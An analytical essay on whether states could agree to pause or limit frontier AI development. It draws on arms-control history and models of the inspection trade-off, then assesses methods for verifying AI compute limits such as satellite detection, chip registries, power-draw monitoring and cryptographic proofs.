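Racing is also expensive, which can make an agreement more attractive. Leicht argues that Britain and the United States agreed to limit their navies in 1922 because Britain could no longer afford the race and the United States had little need for more ships. In Gan's example, saved development costs are also a large part of what each state gains from a pause. But today's leading AI companies, unlike those navies, expect their spending to bring in revenue.

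A good substitute would reduce the sacrifice that compliance requires, as it did for CFCs. For AI, the substitute would have to be a safer kind of system with similar economic and military benefits. Existing models are a partial substitute, since companies could keep selling them during a pause, but they would not give a state the decisive advantage it might expect from superintelligence. The heads of AI companies who called for slower development in September may have had commercial motives as well as safety concerns, because a limit on everyone would also protect a company from its rivals. DuPont's support for a treaty on CFCs still helped, even though its motives were similarly mixed.

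### The case that restraint costs too much

McBride and Thierer (2025), in *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties*, argue that the United States leads in AI and would be foolish to accept binding limits on it, because the countries that control AI will gain power over the rest. They say AI already speeds up research, improves health care and strengthens American defences, and that a treaty that slowed it would sacrifice these benefits. In their view, authoritarian governments would ignore the limits and use the time to catch up or pull ahead. They add that limits on what AI systems can do might also restrict speech, which the US Constitution protects.

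They do not put a figure on these losses, and Roussel and colleagues measure losses only relative to the value of winning the race, so neither work allows a comparison like EPA's. But if AI will transform the economy and the balance of power, even a short delay could cost far more than the Montreal Protocol did.

The argument about China is weaker against a mutual pause, because China would have to stop too. McBride and Thierer reply that China would cheat, and that no government will grant the access needed to detect the cheating. This is a serious objection, but their claim that such agreements will "never bind illiberal nations" is too strong. Leicht notes that Iran mostly complied with the 2015 nuclear agreement, which China and Russia also supported, although that agreement did not last.

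McBride and Thierer also think people have exaggerated the dangers of AI. They wrote in January 2025, before the AI incidents of 2026, which make it harder to dismiss a loss of control as speculation. Roussel and colleagues argue that if losing control of AI would be bad enough, a pause serves each state's own interest.

The objection that a pause would sacrifice medical and economic gains is harder to answer. A pause would only postpone those gains, but some people would die waiting for a cure. Suppose a government values a future with safe superintelligence at 100, subtracts 2 for each year of delay, and values a catastrophe at zero. If a two-year pause cut the risk of catastrophe from 40% to 10%, as in Gan's example, the expected value would rise from 60 to about 86. If it cut the risk from 5% to 3%, the expected value would fall from 95 to about 93. People who agree about the benefits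 of AI may therefore disagree about a pause because they disagree about how much danger it would remove. The Kyoto Protocol was weakened by the same disagreement.

### What an easy signature is worth

Some states joined the Kyoto Protocol because it required little of them. It set no limits on emissions from China or India. Russia promised to keep its emissions at or below their 1990 level, but economic troubles had already cut them by 30%, so it could expect to sell its spare permits. Germany's original target was an 8% cut, and its emissions had already fallen 10% after East German industry collapsed. However, it accepted a 21% cut when the European Union divided up its joint target.

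Other members had to make real cuts and at first did not. By 2003, Canada's emissions were 24% above their 1990 level, although it had ratified a promise to cut them by 6%. Emissions in the United States, which had refused to join, had risen by 13%. Canada still had several years to meet its target, but Sunstein suspects that some governments ratified as "cheap talk", a way to show concern without expecting to be bound. Governments later replaced Kyoto's approach with the Paris Agreement, which lets each country choose its own target.

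States with no frontier developer could easily sign a pause on frontier training, since they have no training runs to stop. But they could do little to get the leading states to join because, as Leicht argues, the governments of these middle powers know less about AI than the governments they want to restrain and have little to offer them.

An easy promise can become valuable if it still applies when circumstances change. Developing countries used few CFCs in 1987, but their use was growing, and the Montreal Protocol gave them ten extra years before they had to cut it. Their promise mattered most in the decades when they would otherwise have become major producers. Similarly, a state with no large data centres could promise never to host an AI training run above a set limit. The state would give up little today, but companies would have one less place to go if the leading states stopped them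 at home.

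## Why inspection that reassures one state exposes another

A promise never to host a large AI training run does little to reassure other governments if they cannot check it. A state may stay out of an agreement because it fears that others will cheat undetected, or because it fears what inspectors would learn about its own military and industry. Giving inspectors wider access makes cheating easier to detect but also reveals more about the states being inspected.

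An inspector who checks an air base for banned missiles may also learn where the fuel tanks are and how many of the permitted aircraft can fly. A rival could use that knowledge in a war. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019), the political scientists Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency-security trade-off and consider it the main reason states keep arming when a limit would save them all money.

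### A model of watching and arming

In Coe and Vaynman's model, one state may arm and another watches it. In each period, they divide something they both want, worth 1 in total. The watching state either proposes a division or takes a costly action, which could be sanctions, an arms build-up or an invasion, for example. The arming state decides whether to admit inspectors and whether to accept the offer. It can then pay for a secret attempt to arm, which may fail. Once it has new weapons, it can demand a larger share.

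Without inspectors, the watching state relies on spies, intercepted messages and satellites. Inspectors make the watching state more likely to detect an attempt to arm, but they may also improve its chances in a conflict. The model leaves out the budget cost of monitoring because it is usually small compared with the price of weapons. That budget cost is the only monitoring cost in Gan's game.

In a deal, the arming state gives up arming in return for better offers. The deal must meet two requirements:

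- **Transparency:** the watching state must detect cheating often enough to deter it.
- **Security:** access must not give the watching state such a military advantage that it would rather exploit the advantage than keep the deal.

A deal without inspectors, which Coe and Vaynman call a closed deal, has to meet only the transparency requirement. In slightly simplified notation, it is possible if:

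*δ*[*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)]*G* ≥ *δλ*(*N* − *P*) − *k*

| Symbol | Meaning | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| *δ* | Value today of a payoff of 1 in the next period | 0.9 |
| *λ* | Chance that one attempt to arm succeeds | 0.1 |
| *τ* | Chance of detecting an attempt that has not yet succeeded | 0.1 |
| *G* | What the two states together gain from a deal | 1 |
| *N* | What a conflict is worth to the arming state once it has new weapons | 8 |
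| *P* | What the arming state gets if the deal ends before it has them | 3 |
| *k* | Cost of one attempt to arm | 0.2 |

The left side is the expected penalty for cheating, and the right side is the temptation to cheat, which is the expected gain from an attempt minus its cost. The watching state can offer at most *G* as a reward for compliance, and it withdraws the reward if the attempt succeeds or is detected. In the example, the temptation is 0.25 and the penalty is only 0.17, so no closed deal is possible. For a closed deal, the watching state would need a 20% chance of detection, twice what its spies and satellites provide.

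Inspectors can supply the difference. A deal with inspectors, or open deal, must satisfy the same inequality with the higher chance of detection, and with *G* and *P* adjusted for what the inspectors reveal. It must also meet the security requirement:

1 + *δA* + *δ*[*λN* + (1 − *λ*)*P*] − *k* ≤ 1/(1 − *δ*)

Here *A* is what a conflict is worth to the watching state while its inspectors have access, and *P* has the same value as in the closed deal. The right side is the value of everything the states will ever divide, which is 10 in the example. The 1 on the left is what they divide in the current period. The rest of the left side is what each state could get by breaking the deal openly, the watching state by using what its inspectors have learned and the arming state by expelling them and then arming. If the left side is larger, no division can satisfy both states. In the example, a division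 can satisfy both only if *A* is at most 6.72.

The next table applies both requirements to four kinds of access, on the assumption that whatever the watching state gains in a conflict, the watched state loses.

| Access | Chance of detection | Chance needed | *A* (limit 6.72) | Is a deal possible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 20% | 6.0 | No, cheating is too easy to hide |
| Limited, with few other secrets nearby | 40% | 22% | 6.2 | Yes |
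| Limited, with many other secrets nearby | 40% | 29% | 6.8 | No, access is too dangerous |
| Anywhere at any time | 90% | 31% | 7.0 | No, access is too dangerous |

The more access inspectors have, the higher the chance of detection must be to deter cheating. Access strengthens the watching state militarily, so that state will give up less to keep the deal, and the arming state has less to lose by cheating.

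In this model, fear of cheating alone cannot prevent an agreement. If inspectors learned nothing of military use, the states could always reach a deal, however strong the temptation to cheat, by adding inspectors until cheating was hard enough to hide. A state may refuse inspectors even when it has no banned weapons.

### Iraq after 1991

After the Gulf War, the United Nations required Iraq to give up its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and sent inspectors to check. Iraq had hidden much of its nuclear programme from American intelligence before the war, so the United States would not rely on satellites and spies. According to Coe and Vaynman, Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but planned to resume them once sanctions ended.

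Iraq obstructed inspectors mostly at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at the sites of his Special Security Office, which concealed weapons and guarded Saddam. The United States was trying to overthrow him at the time. The CIA had penetrated the inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup. In captured recordings, Saddam and senior officials discuss whether the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. American leaders took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons.

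Coe and Vaynman conclude that the United States and Iraq would have avoided the 2003 war if inspections had posed no danger to Saddam. That seems too strong. Inspectors returned in November 2002 and entered a presidential palace within a week, but the United States invaded the following March. The trade-off explains Iraq's conduct in the 1990s better than it explains the American decision to invade.

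### Warships between the wars

The naval powers limited their largest warships in the Washington and London treaties of 1922 and 1930 without inspections. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, so a navy could learn of an illegal one from spies or newspapers in time to respond. Small breaches of the tonnage limits were harder to spot but mattered less.

Armies and air forces were harder to limit. Conscription gave a country a large reserve of trained men, and a factory that made airliners could soon make bombers. Governments would have needed inspectors to check any limits, and Britain did not want them. Its military stocks had run so low that the head of the navy spoke of the "bareness of the cupboard". Britain had promised in 1925 to help defend France against Germany, and if inspections showed France how little Britain had, France might stop believing the promise. American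 officials worried that inspections would show Japan how weakly the United States had defended the Philippines.

Coe and Vaynman argue that inspections could have worked, because Britain and France were satisfied with the inspections they had imposed on Germany after the First World War. But the inspectors' job was harder than this suggests, because many machines in German factories had both civilian and military uses, and at least one firm made artillery under cover of railway work.

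States could have made cheating on a tank ban easier to spot by banning civilian motor vehicles too, but that would have done enormous damage to their economies. A wider ban can reduce the need for inspectors, but only if states are willing to give up the civilian benefits.

### The Baruch Plan

In 1946 Bernard Baruch, the American delegate to the atomic talks, proposed that an international authority own or manage every plant that could make material for a bomb and control the supply of uranium. Under the Baruch Plan, the authority's inspectors would look for hidden plants, and no state could veto punishment for violations. The United States, which had about nine bombs, would give them up only after the system was working.

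The plan called for so much access because even a few hidden bombs would be decisive once every state had disarmed. The experts whose earlier work shaped the plan had also concluded that inspectors could not prevent cheating if national governments ran the plants, because reactor fuel and bomb material come from much the same process.

This would have required the Soviet Union to show foreigners its mines and some of its most important industry while the United States was still the only country with atomic bombs. Inspectors could have brought home a list of targets. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, instead proposed that states first ban atomic bombs and destroy existing ones within three months, then settle the details of control later. The United States would then have disarmed without knowing whether the Soviet Union was building a bomb, which it was. In 1947 the Soviet government offered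 periodic inspections of declared plants, but these would not reliably have found undeclared ones.

The American plan failed the security requirement and the Soviet plan failed the transparency requirement. Even so, a better inspection scheme might not have saved the talks. Coe and Vaynman's model assumes that the watching state can offer enough to make restraint worthwhile, but Stalin may have wanted a bomb whatever he was offered.

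### Three inspections or seven

The United States wanted inspections to enforce a ban on underground nuclear tests because instruments could not always distinguish a small explosion from an earthquake. The Soviet government accepted that inspections might sometimes help but feared that compulsory visits would become a cover for spying, as Coe and Vaynman note. By 1963 the dispute had narrowed to how many inspections to allow each year. Khrushchev had offered two or three in December 1962. The United States had asked for eight to ten and came down to seven, but neither side would move further.

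The number of inspections mattered because more visits gave inspectors a better chance of reaching a secret test site. Suppose that instruments record 50 unexplained tremors a year, five of which are secret tests, and inspectors choose which ones to visit at random. They would have a 28% chance of reaching at least one test site with three visits and a 55% chance with seven. Real inspectors would do better by choosing the most suspicious tremors.

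Four more visits would therefore have made cheating much riskier, but they probably would not have exposed many more secrets, especially if Soviet officials had escorted the inspectors. Politics probably explains more of the deadlock. Khrushchev believed that American officials had told his negotiators three visits would be enough, and he had won over his colleagues on that basis. President Kennedy had to satisfy the Senate, and many senators thought even seven were too few. The 1963 treaty avoided the problem by allowing underground tests.

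### How the superpowers found acceptable checks

Later agreements succeeded when the United States and the Soviet Union either did without inspectors or restricted what inspectors could see. In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on long-range missiles and bombers, with inspections on both sides' territory. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials privately doubted that they could accept such inspections themselves. By 1972 both sides had satellites good enough to verify limits on missile launchers without inspectors, and they signed SALT I. The agreement limited launchers rather than missiles because satellites could count silos but not the missiles in storage.

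Satellites could not track the medium-range missiles that the United States and the Soviet Union discussed in the 1980s, because the missiles were small enough to move by truck at night. So the United States first proposed inspections at any time and place. American agencies then realised that Soviet inspectors would have the same right to visit stealth aircraft factories.

The hardest problem was a Soviet factory that made both the SS-20, which the treaty would ban, and the SS-25, which it would not. The first stages of the two missiles looked the same, but the second stages had different dimensions. American engineers designed an X-ray scanner for the factory gate that could measure a missile's second stage inside its closed container. Inspectors could then tell whether a missile was banned and learn little else about the permitted ones.

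Soviet leaders had also changed their minds about the danger of inspections. When the Politburo discussed inspections of conventional forces in 1986, the head of the general staff objected that foreigners would see how disorganised his divisions were. The political leaders overruled him, deciding that inspections would embarrass the generals without weakening the country. The Soviet Union and the United States signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in December 1987.

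### Why some technologies are harder to inspect

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) traces the difficulty of inspection to two features of a technology. Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell its military uses from its civilian ones, which determines how much checking a limit needs. Integration is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. When a technology is widely used, inspectors are more likely to come across secrets unrelated to the agreement.

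Vaynman and Volpe classify 24 military technologies. Some changed over time, so there are 29 cases in all.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | 2 cases, including long-range missiles since 1970. States reached agreements with few technical obstacles. | 16 cases, including warships, aircraft and tanks. States often agreed but used their own intelligence or restricted inspections. |
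| **Hard to tell apart** | 6 cases, including nuclear and chemical technology. States reached some agreements, with intrusive inspections or a narrow scope. | 5 cases: cyber weapons, drones, motor vehicles, biotechnology since 1953 and space technology since 1970. The only major agreement was the Biological Weapons Convention. |

Nuclear technology shows why states can accept inspection more easily when a technology has few uses. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, so the inspectors who enforce the Non-Proliferation Treaty need close access. But such plants usually stand apart from other military sites, so this access reveals little about those sites. In 1967, West German officials worried that inspectors from the Soviet bloc would steal industrial secrets, but they did not mention any danger to their armed forces.

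Space technology moved from the easiest group for arms control to the hardest. In the 1960s American analysts could usually tell what a Soviet satellite was for. By the late 1970s both countries had spacecraft that could approach a satellite to repair or wreck it, and Soviet negotiators wanted to treat the American space shuttle as a weapon. The Reagan administration told Congress in 1984 that inspecting spacecraft could reveal too much, and three attempts to ban anti-satellite weapons failed.

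### Missiles and microbes

The contrast between missiles and biological weapons is especially clear because the superpowers signed treaties on both in 1972, neither with inspections. SALT I, the missile treaty, did not need inspections because satellites could identify the missiles. In the early 1960s the Soviet Union launched satellites and tested missiles with the same rockets from the same sites, but by 1970 its missiles sat in silos that looked nothing like a space centre. Better satellites and more recognisable missiles both made SALT I possible, and it is hard to say which mattered more.

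The Biological Weapons Convention needed checks but had none. A laboratory that studies a disease to make a vaccine uses much the same equipment and microbes as one that studies it to make a weapon. The negotiators left out inspections because the Soviet Union would not have accepted them. The Soviet Union then secretly expanded its biological weapons programme. Later talks on adding inspections collapsed in 2001 and 2002. By then, biotechnology companies had valuable secrets and lobbied hard against inspections.

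Those companies can't explain the original omission, because genetic engineering only became practical in 1973. Vaynman and Volpe suggest it happened because the United States had already decided to give up its own biological weapons as militarily useless and assumed that the Soviet Union had little reason to cheat. In terms of Coe and Vaynman's model, the United States badly underestimated *N*.

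Chemical weapons also complicate the theory. Like biotechnology, chemical technology has few military uses and many civilian ones, and the two are hard to tell apart. Yet the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 has intrusive inspections. Vaynman and Volpe point out that the chemical industry was older, had fewer secrets worth stealing and was used to regulation. This is plausible, but it means the two features did not determine the outcome by themselves. The group of technologies that should be hardest to control is also small, and it includes motor vehicles, which states never had much reason to ban.

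AI seems to belong in that group too, since soldiers and civilians use the same chips and often the same models. The chemical treaty suggests that states can sometimes agree on inspections even when a technology is important to the civilian economy, if the companies that own the secrets accept inspection.

### Other reasons states refuse limits

Domestic politics is the traditional explanation for why the superpowers agreed on so little. Coe and Vaynman reply that hawks and doves mostly disagreed about how likely the other side was to cheat and how much cheating would matter. If inspections had been harmless, each government could have accepted enough of them to satisfy the other's hawks.

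However, some hawks might have opposed a treaty even if its inspections were perfect. Coe and Vaynman themselves report that the United States sometimes proposed inspections it would not have accepted, expecting the Soviet Union to refuse and take the blame. A government that wants to keep its weapons can therefore use the trade-off as an excuse. Domestic politics also influenced how dangerous inspections seemed. The Soviet Union came to accept them partly because Mikhail Gorbachev's government stopped deferring to its generals.

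States may also refuse a deal because they want superiority. Coe and Vaynman answer that a state should prefer to have its advantage without paying for an arms race, so a deal could leave the stronger side ahead. That works only if the two sides agree on who would win the race. If each expects to win, no division will satisfy both, however much inspectors can see.

Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement* (2026) counts about 225 arms control agreements since 1713 and argues that they become more likely when political upheaval in one state makes others less sure of its intentions. States that used to rely on informal trust may hedge by signing an agreement with light monitoring. States that expected a rival to cheat may now risk an agreement, but only with strong monitoring.

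Suppose an inspected agreement is worth 10 to a state if its rival is sincere and −5 if the rival cheats, minus 1 in either case for the burden of inspections. If the state thinks its rival is 10% likely to be sincere, the agreement is worth −4.5, so it refuses. If a change of leader raises that chance to 50%, the agreement is worth 1.5, so the state has a reason to try it even though it still doesn't trust its rival. Without inspectors, the outcome if the rival cheats might be −20 instead of −5, and the agreement would be worth −5 even at 50%.

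The INF Treaty fits this pattern. Gorbachev was a fairly new leader whose intentions Americans debated, and his advisers noticed that President Reagan was in political trouble at home. But negotiators also had to find inspections that both sides could tolerate, so the case supports both theories. Political change can make a government willing to accept an intrusive inspection even though the inspection is still risky.

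### The end of New START

New START was the last treaty that limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons. It allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers, as *After New START* (2026) explains. Satellites can't show how many warheads a missile carries, so the treaty also relied on inspections and data exchanges.

The two countries stopped inspections in 2020 because of the pandemic. The United States tried to restart them in 2022, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, but Russia refused and suspended its participation in the treaty in February 2023. President Putin said that Russia could not let Americans inspect its nuclear sites while the United States and its allies sought its defeat in Ukraine, according to the Star Tribune's *The last US-Russia nuclear pact expires*. He also accused the West of helping Ukraine attack Russian bomber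 bases.

This fits the trade-off. Russia had accepted the same inspections for nine years, and they became more dangerous when it went to war with a country that the United States was arming. But Putin may also have wanted something to bargain with. The Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink* notes that he made Russia's return to the treaty conditional on ending American support for Ukraine and bringing Britain and France into arms talks. Neither demand would have limited what inspectors could see.

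Without inspections, American officials became less sure that Russia was complying. In their report for 2024, quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*, they judged that Russia "may have exceeded the deployed warhead limit by a small number" for part of the year.

The trade-off explains less about why the limits themselves ended. In September 2025 Putin offered to observe them for another year without verification. President Trump called this a good idea but never formally replied, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (Liang, 2026) reports that the American government objected that the treaty omitted Russia's short-range nuclear weapons, and that it also wanted to restrain China's growing arsenal. China refused to negotiate, saying that the United States and Russia should cut their much larger arsenals first.

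Inspections still mattered somewhat to the decision, since a limit is worth less when nobody can check it. Thomas Wright, a former Biden administration official, told RFE/RL that the treaty had been a "zombie" since 2023. But the main dispute in 2026 was over which states and weapons a new treaty should cover. In Shenzhen in November, Trump, Xi and Putin agreed to hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi, Putin hold first-ever three-way talks* (2026). That brought China into the discussion but did not replace the expired limits.

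## How far AI limits could be checked without revealing secrets

New START inspections drew on decades of practice with missiles, but an AI agreement would have much less experience to draw on, even for a modest rule. Suppose the United States and China agree to declare in advance every AI training run above a fixed amount of compute. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, uses this case to ask how well the lessons of arms control apply to AI.

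The rule would warn each state of what the other was about to build, so that neither was taken by surprise, but it would not stop either from training anything. Daley thinks both states could want such a rule if neither expects a short lead to become permanent. A leading state that expected a lasting monopoly would have little reason to give warning, however good the checks were.

### What inspectors need to know and what else they would learn

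According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, verification requires inspectors to confirm both that declared work is what its owner claims and that nobody is doing large-scale work without declaring it. For declared training runs, they need to establish three facts.

| Fact to establish | Useful evidence | What else the evidence could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| How many AI chips each state has, and where | Sales records, serial numbers, site visits | How much compute the state could mobilise in a crisis, and which sites serve its armed forces |
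| What the chips are doing | Power use, network traffic, work logs | When military or intelligence projects are busy, and how often equipment fails |
| How large each declared run is | Size of the model, amount of data, running time | How a company trains its models, and when the next one may be ready |

These secrets are hard to keep apart because one cluster of chips may serve a company's customers, its researchers and an intelligence agency.

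The next table compares the main ways to check AI limits. Its readiness ratings draw mostly on *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), which assesses 20 mechanisms.

| Method | What it can prove | What it can leak | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites and intelligence | A large data centre exists | Whatever a rival can collect without permission | In use |
| Chip accounting | Who owns the chips and where they are | National capacity and military sites | Partly ready |
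| Data-centre inspection | Declared chips are present, and on or off | Layout, equipment and other users' work | Ready |
| Tamper-evident records | Chips did the work their owner declared | Timing and size of experiments | Early tests |
| Cryptographic or hardware proofs | One claim, such as the size of a run | Little else, if they work as designed | Research |

### Finding the data centres and counting the chips

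Satellites can reliably find data centres that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough for 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, according to *How to Catch a GPU*. A site that size needs large cooling equipment, which looks out of place beside a fairly small building, whereas a site with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of cooling as a hospital or supermarket.

Whether satellites are good enough to check a limit on training depends on how high the limit is. Proposed limits range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. The table shows how long a hidden cluster would need to reach each limit, assuming each chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about 40% of an H100's maximum.

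| Threshold (operations) | 10,000 chips | 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 3 days | 7 hours |
| 10²⁵ | 29 days | 3 days |
| 10²⁶ | 290 days | 29 days |
| 10²⁷ | 8 years | 290 days |

A site too small for satellites to find could exceed a low threshold within weeks but would take years to reach the highest one. However, *How to Catch a GPU* does not rule out that a state could hide a site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

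Counting chips would narrow this gap. One company, TSMC, makes almost all advanced logic chips, and only three make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, so inspectors could follow new chips from the factory. Existing chips are harder to track. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to their owners, but its catalogue of large data centres covers only 15% of the total. With more work, researchers could probably trace many of the others, which would leave roughly a million unaccounted for.

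A registry could record where each chip goes, and the chip could help confirm its location. A server at a known place sends the chip a coded message and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick reply shows that the chip is nearby. Ansari cites an estimate that a few dozen servers could do this for less than $1 million over several years. But a complete registry would also show a rival where a country's armed forces keep their chips.

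Some checks reveal fewer secrets. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes checking whether a buyer's declared use of its chips fits its line of business, and rates this method as fairly established and not invasive. The method could expose a buyer whose declared use is implausible, but it could not measure a training run.

### Looking inside the data centre

Inspectors could visit data centres now, and there is a precedent for keeping inspectors on site. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) describes how the START I treaty let each side keep inspectors at certain missile plants around the clock. These inspectors could check only vehicles and containers large enough to hold an item limited by the treaty. Inspectors at a data centre could similarly count the chips that entered and left.

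It is much harder to tell what the chips are doing. One option is to measure their electricity use from outside. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded 23.4 hours of the current an AI chip drew while it was idle, training a model, or running a finished model (inference). A program learned the patterns of idling and inference and flagged anything else. It flagged at least 99.9% of the short stretches of prohibited training, including training Kimpson had disguised in five ways. When hidden training alternated with inference, the program caught all 188 episodes, typically within three seconds.

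The result is impressive, but the program also raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate, separate monitors on 10,000 chips would raise more than 1,000 false alarms an hour. The method can also fail without warning if the operator corrupts the original recording of permitted work. An agreement to declare large runs would still allow training, so inspectors would need to know how much took place. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) finds that power readings alone put only a loose limit on hidden work, although further checks tighten it.

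False alarms could ruin an agreement. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* warns that an agreement will collapse if states treat every fault as cheating, but will deter nobody if they accept every excuse. It recommends that states agree beforehand on steps for investigating an alarm, with more disclosure at each step.

### Records and proofs that hide the data

To check the size of a training run, inspectors could require the company to save copies of the model at intervals and give them a digital fingerprint of each copy, a short code that changes if the copy does. Inspectors would later pick an interval, rerun that part of the training on a small cluster that both states had secured, and compare the result with the company's records. If it matched, they could work out the compute for that part and check the run's total against the chips' power use. Both states would need to trust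 the cluster's security, because the company's model and data would have to be loaded onto it.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a way to collect such evidence from the data that enters and leaves a cluster, without needing a processor that both sides trust. The method is not designed to detect undeclared chips.

A zero-knowledge proof could reveal even less. It convinces a checker that a claim about hidden data is true without disclosing anything else about the data, as *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) explains. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) distinguishes proofs by what they certify. Some show that a particular model produced an output. Others show that a company carried out every training step on the data and model it had committed to, which is closest to what the declaration rule requires. A third kind, which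 takes less computation, certifies only a property of the training, such as the finished model's score on inputs an auditor chose.

Researchers disagree about how soon such proofs could cover a frontier training run. Ansari cites earlier work describing them as too inefficient at that scale, but Peigné, Nguyen and Wang (2026), in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, argue that they can work. Even a perfect proof would cover only the run that a company submits, so it could not reveal a hidden data centre.

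Chips could also measure their own work, but each state would worry that the other had built in a secret weakness. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) suggests passing everything through two security processors, one from each side, and locking the device if they disagree. Inspectors would also take apart a random sample of finished devices. If 1,000 devices were compromised and inspectors tested one in every 1,000 devices, they would have a 63% chance of finding at least one compromised device.

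Ansari cites an estimate that such chips would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to deploy widely, so a programme that began now would finish between 2032 and 2034. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (2026) instead proposes equipment that engineers could add quickly to existing data centres.

### Why better monitoring can make agreement harder

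Daley argues that fear of spying and fear of cheating reinforce each other. In the declaration case, China might worry that hourly power records would show when its military laboratories were busy, and offer monthly totals instead. American officials could not tell from a monthly total whether a particular run had crossed the threshold. Opponents in the Senate would call the agreement unverifiable and demand site visits. Those visits would expose more than the hourly records, so China would have more reason to restrict access.

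Better analysis does not necessarily break this cycle. Software that detects a prohibited run in a set of records may also reveal a laboratory's research schedule. A government must also consider what a rival could learn from the same records with the AI systems available in ten years.

Engineers also cannot decide how much doubt is acceptable. During the debates over a nuclear test ban, opponents pointed out that a tester could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. The effect was real, but no one was sure how well it could be used in practice. Opponents assumed that muffling would be easy, while supporters stressed the difficulty and the risk of discovery. Daley expects similar arguments about how small a hidden training run inspectors must be able to find.

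States may tend to fall into this cycle, but they have escaped it before, as with the X-ray scanner at the Soviet missile factory. Daley wants AI checks to be just as narrow, which he calls filterability. The equipment would separate evidence of compliance from everything else, and the inspected state could verify what inspectors had collected, kept and passed on. For example, a sealed device might report only whether a run had stayed below the threshold.

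Even such short answers could reveal something if there were enough of them. A year of daily reports might show how often a laboratory starts a large experiment, especially if a rival combined them with satellite images and hiring records. Researchers have measured and reduced leakage in six small verification tasks, but Daley notes that nobody has shown this would work for a whole agreement against a determined state.

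It also matters who employs the inspectors. Daley imagines a secretariat that both states govern jointly. That would be unusual. *Who Watches?*, from the Alva Myrdal Centre in Sweden, finds that the parties inspected each other in 58 of 61 verification arrangements under two-state agreements. If the United States and China did the same, each would hand its data directly to a rival government.

### Why a compute threshold loses accuracy

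A compute threshold would become a poorer guide to danger over time, even if compute were measured perfectly. If better algorithms halved the compute needed for a given ability every year, then after about three years and four months a run of 10²⁵ operations would produce a model as capable as one that used to take 10²⁶. A hidden cluster of 10,000 chips could then train that model in 29 days instead of 290, and if the threshold were still 10²⁶, the company would not have to declare it.

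States could lower the threshold, but they would then have to find much smaller sites and monitor many more companies. Growth in spending creates pressure to raise it instead. The European Union's AI Act applies extra duties to models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, but the compute used for frontier training has doubled roughly every six months. Ansari notes that some scholars already want to raise the threshold to 10²⁶. A treaty would need a procedure for revising the threshold, and each revision could reopen negotiations.

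Models can also gain abilities after the main training run. Developers can train an existing model further, transfer skills from a larger model to a smaller one, or let a model compute for longer before it answers. Any of these might add dangerous abilities without a new run above the threshold. States would ideally limit the abilities themselves, but tests can't yet establish the upper limit of what a model could do, according to *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026). A model that fails a test may pass it after more training or with better instructions.

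Much of this work happens inside companies before they release anything. Fudenberg and Koh found that restraint is harder to sustain the longer such progress stays hidden, which is a good reason to require declarations before training starts. If inspectors discover a training run only after the company has copied the finished model, most of the time available to respond may already have passed.

### Which commitments states could accept now

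States could most easily accept promises that need little inspection, such as a promise to warn each other about AI incidents. Bessent proposed such warnings in September, according to TechSpot's *US and China could start warning each other about dangerous AI incidents* (2026). A government can act on a warning without entering the other country's data centres.

The two states could probably also declare their largest data centres and any training run above a high threshold, such as 10²⁷ operations. They could check the sites using satellites, sales records and limited visits, but would have to take the declared size of each run largely on trust. That may be tolerable because the rule lets both states keep training. A state that failed to detect a false declaration would have less warning of the other's progress, but its own programme would have continued. The same checks would be much less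 reassuring if the state had stopped its programme under the agreement.

Audited reports from companies could come next. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, proposes that companies regularly report how much compute they use for AI research, safety research and serving customers, and that outside auditors check the figures. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, think basic logs would not be enough to verify a slowdown, but that extra measures could limit the error to about 6%. That accuracy would be useful for tracking broad trends, but at a company with a million H100s, 6% of the compute would be enough for a run of 10²⁶ operations in about seven weeks.

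A cap that allowed some training would have to wait for better tools, especially if the cap were low. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification*, explains that checking that training stays within a limit is probably harder than checking that chips run only permitted models. Limits on a model's abilities would have to wait even longer.

A complete halt may be easier to verify than a moderate limit, because inspectors can see whether a data centre has power. David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, suggests in the summary *Recent work on AI workload verification* that a pause on training today would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites. States would then lose the income from existing models and the chance to build new ones. Better verification tools would let them switch the data centres back on,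 so they would lose less by joining a strict agreement.

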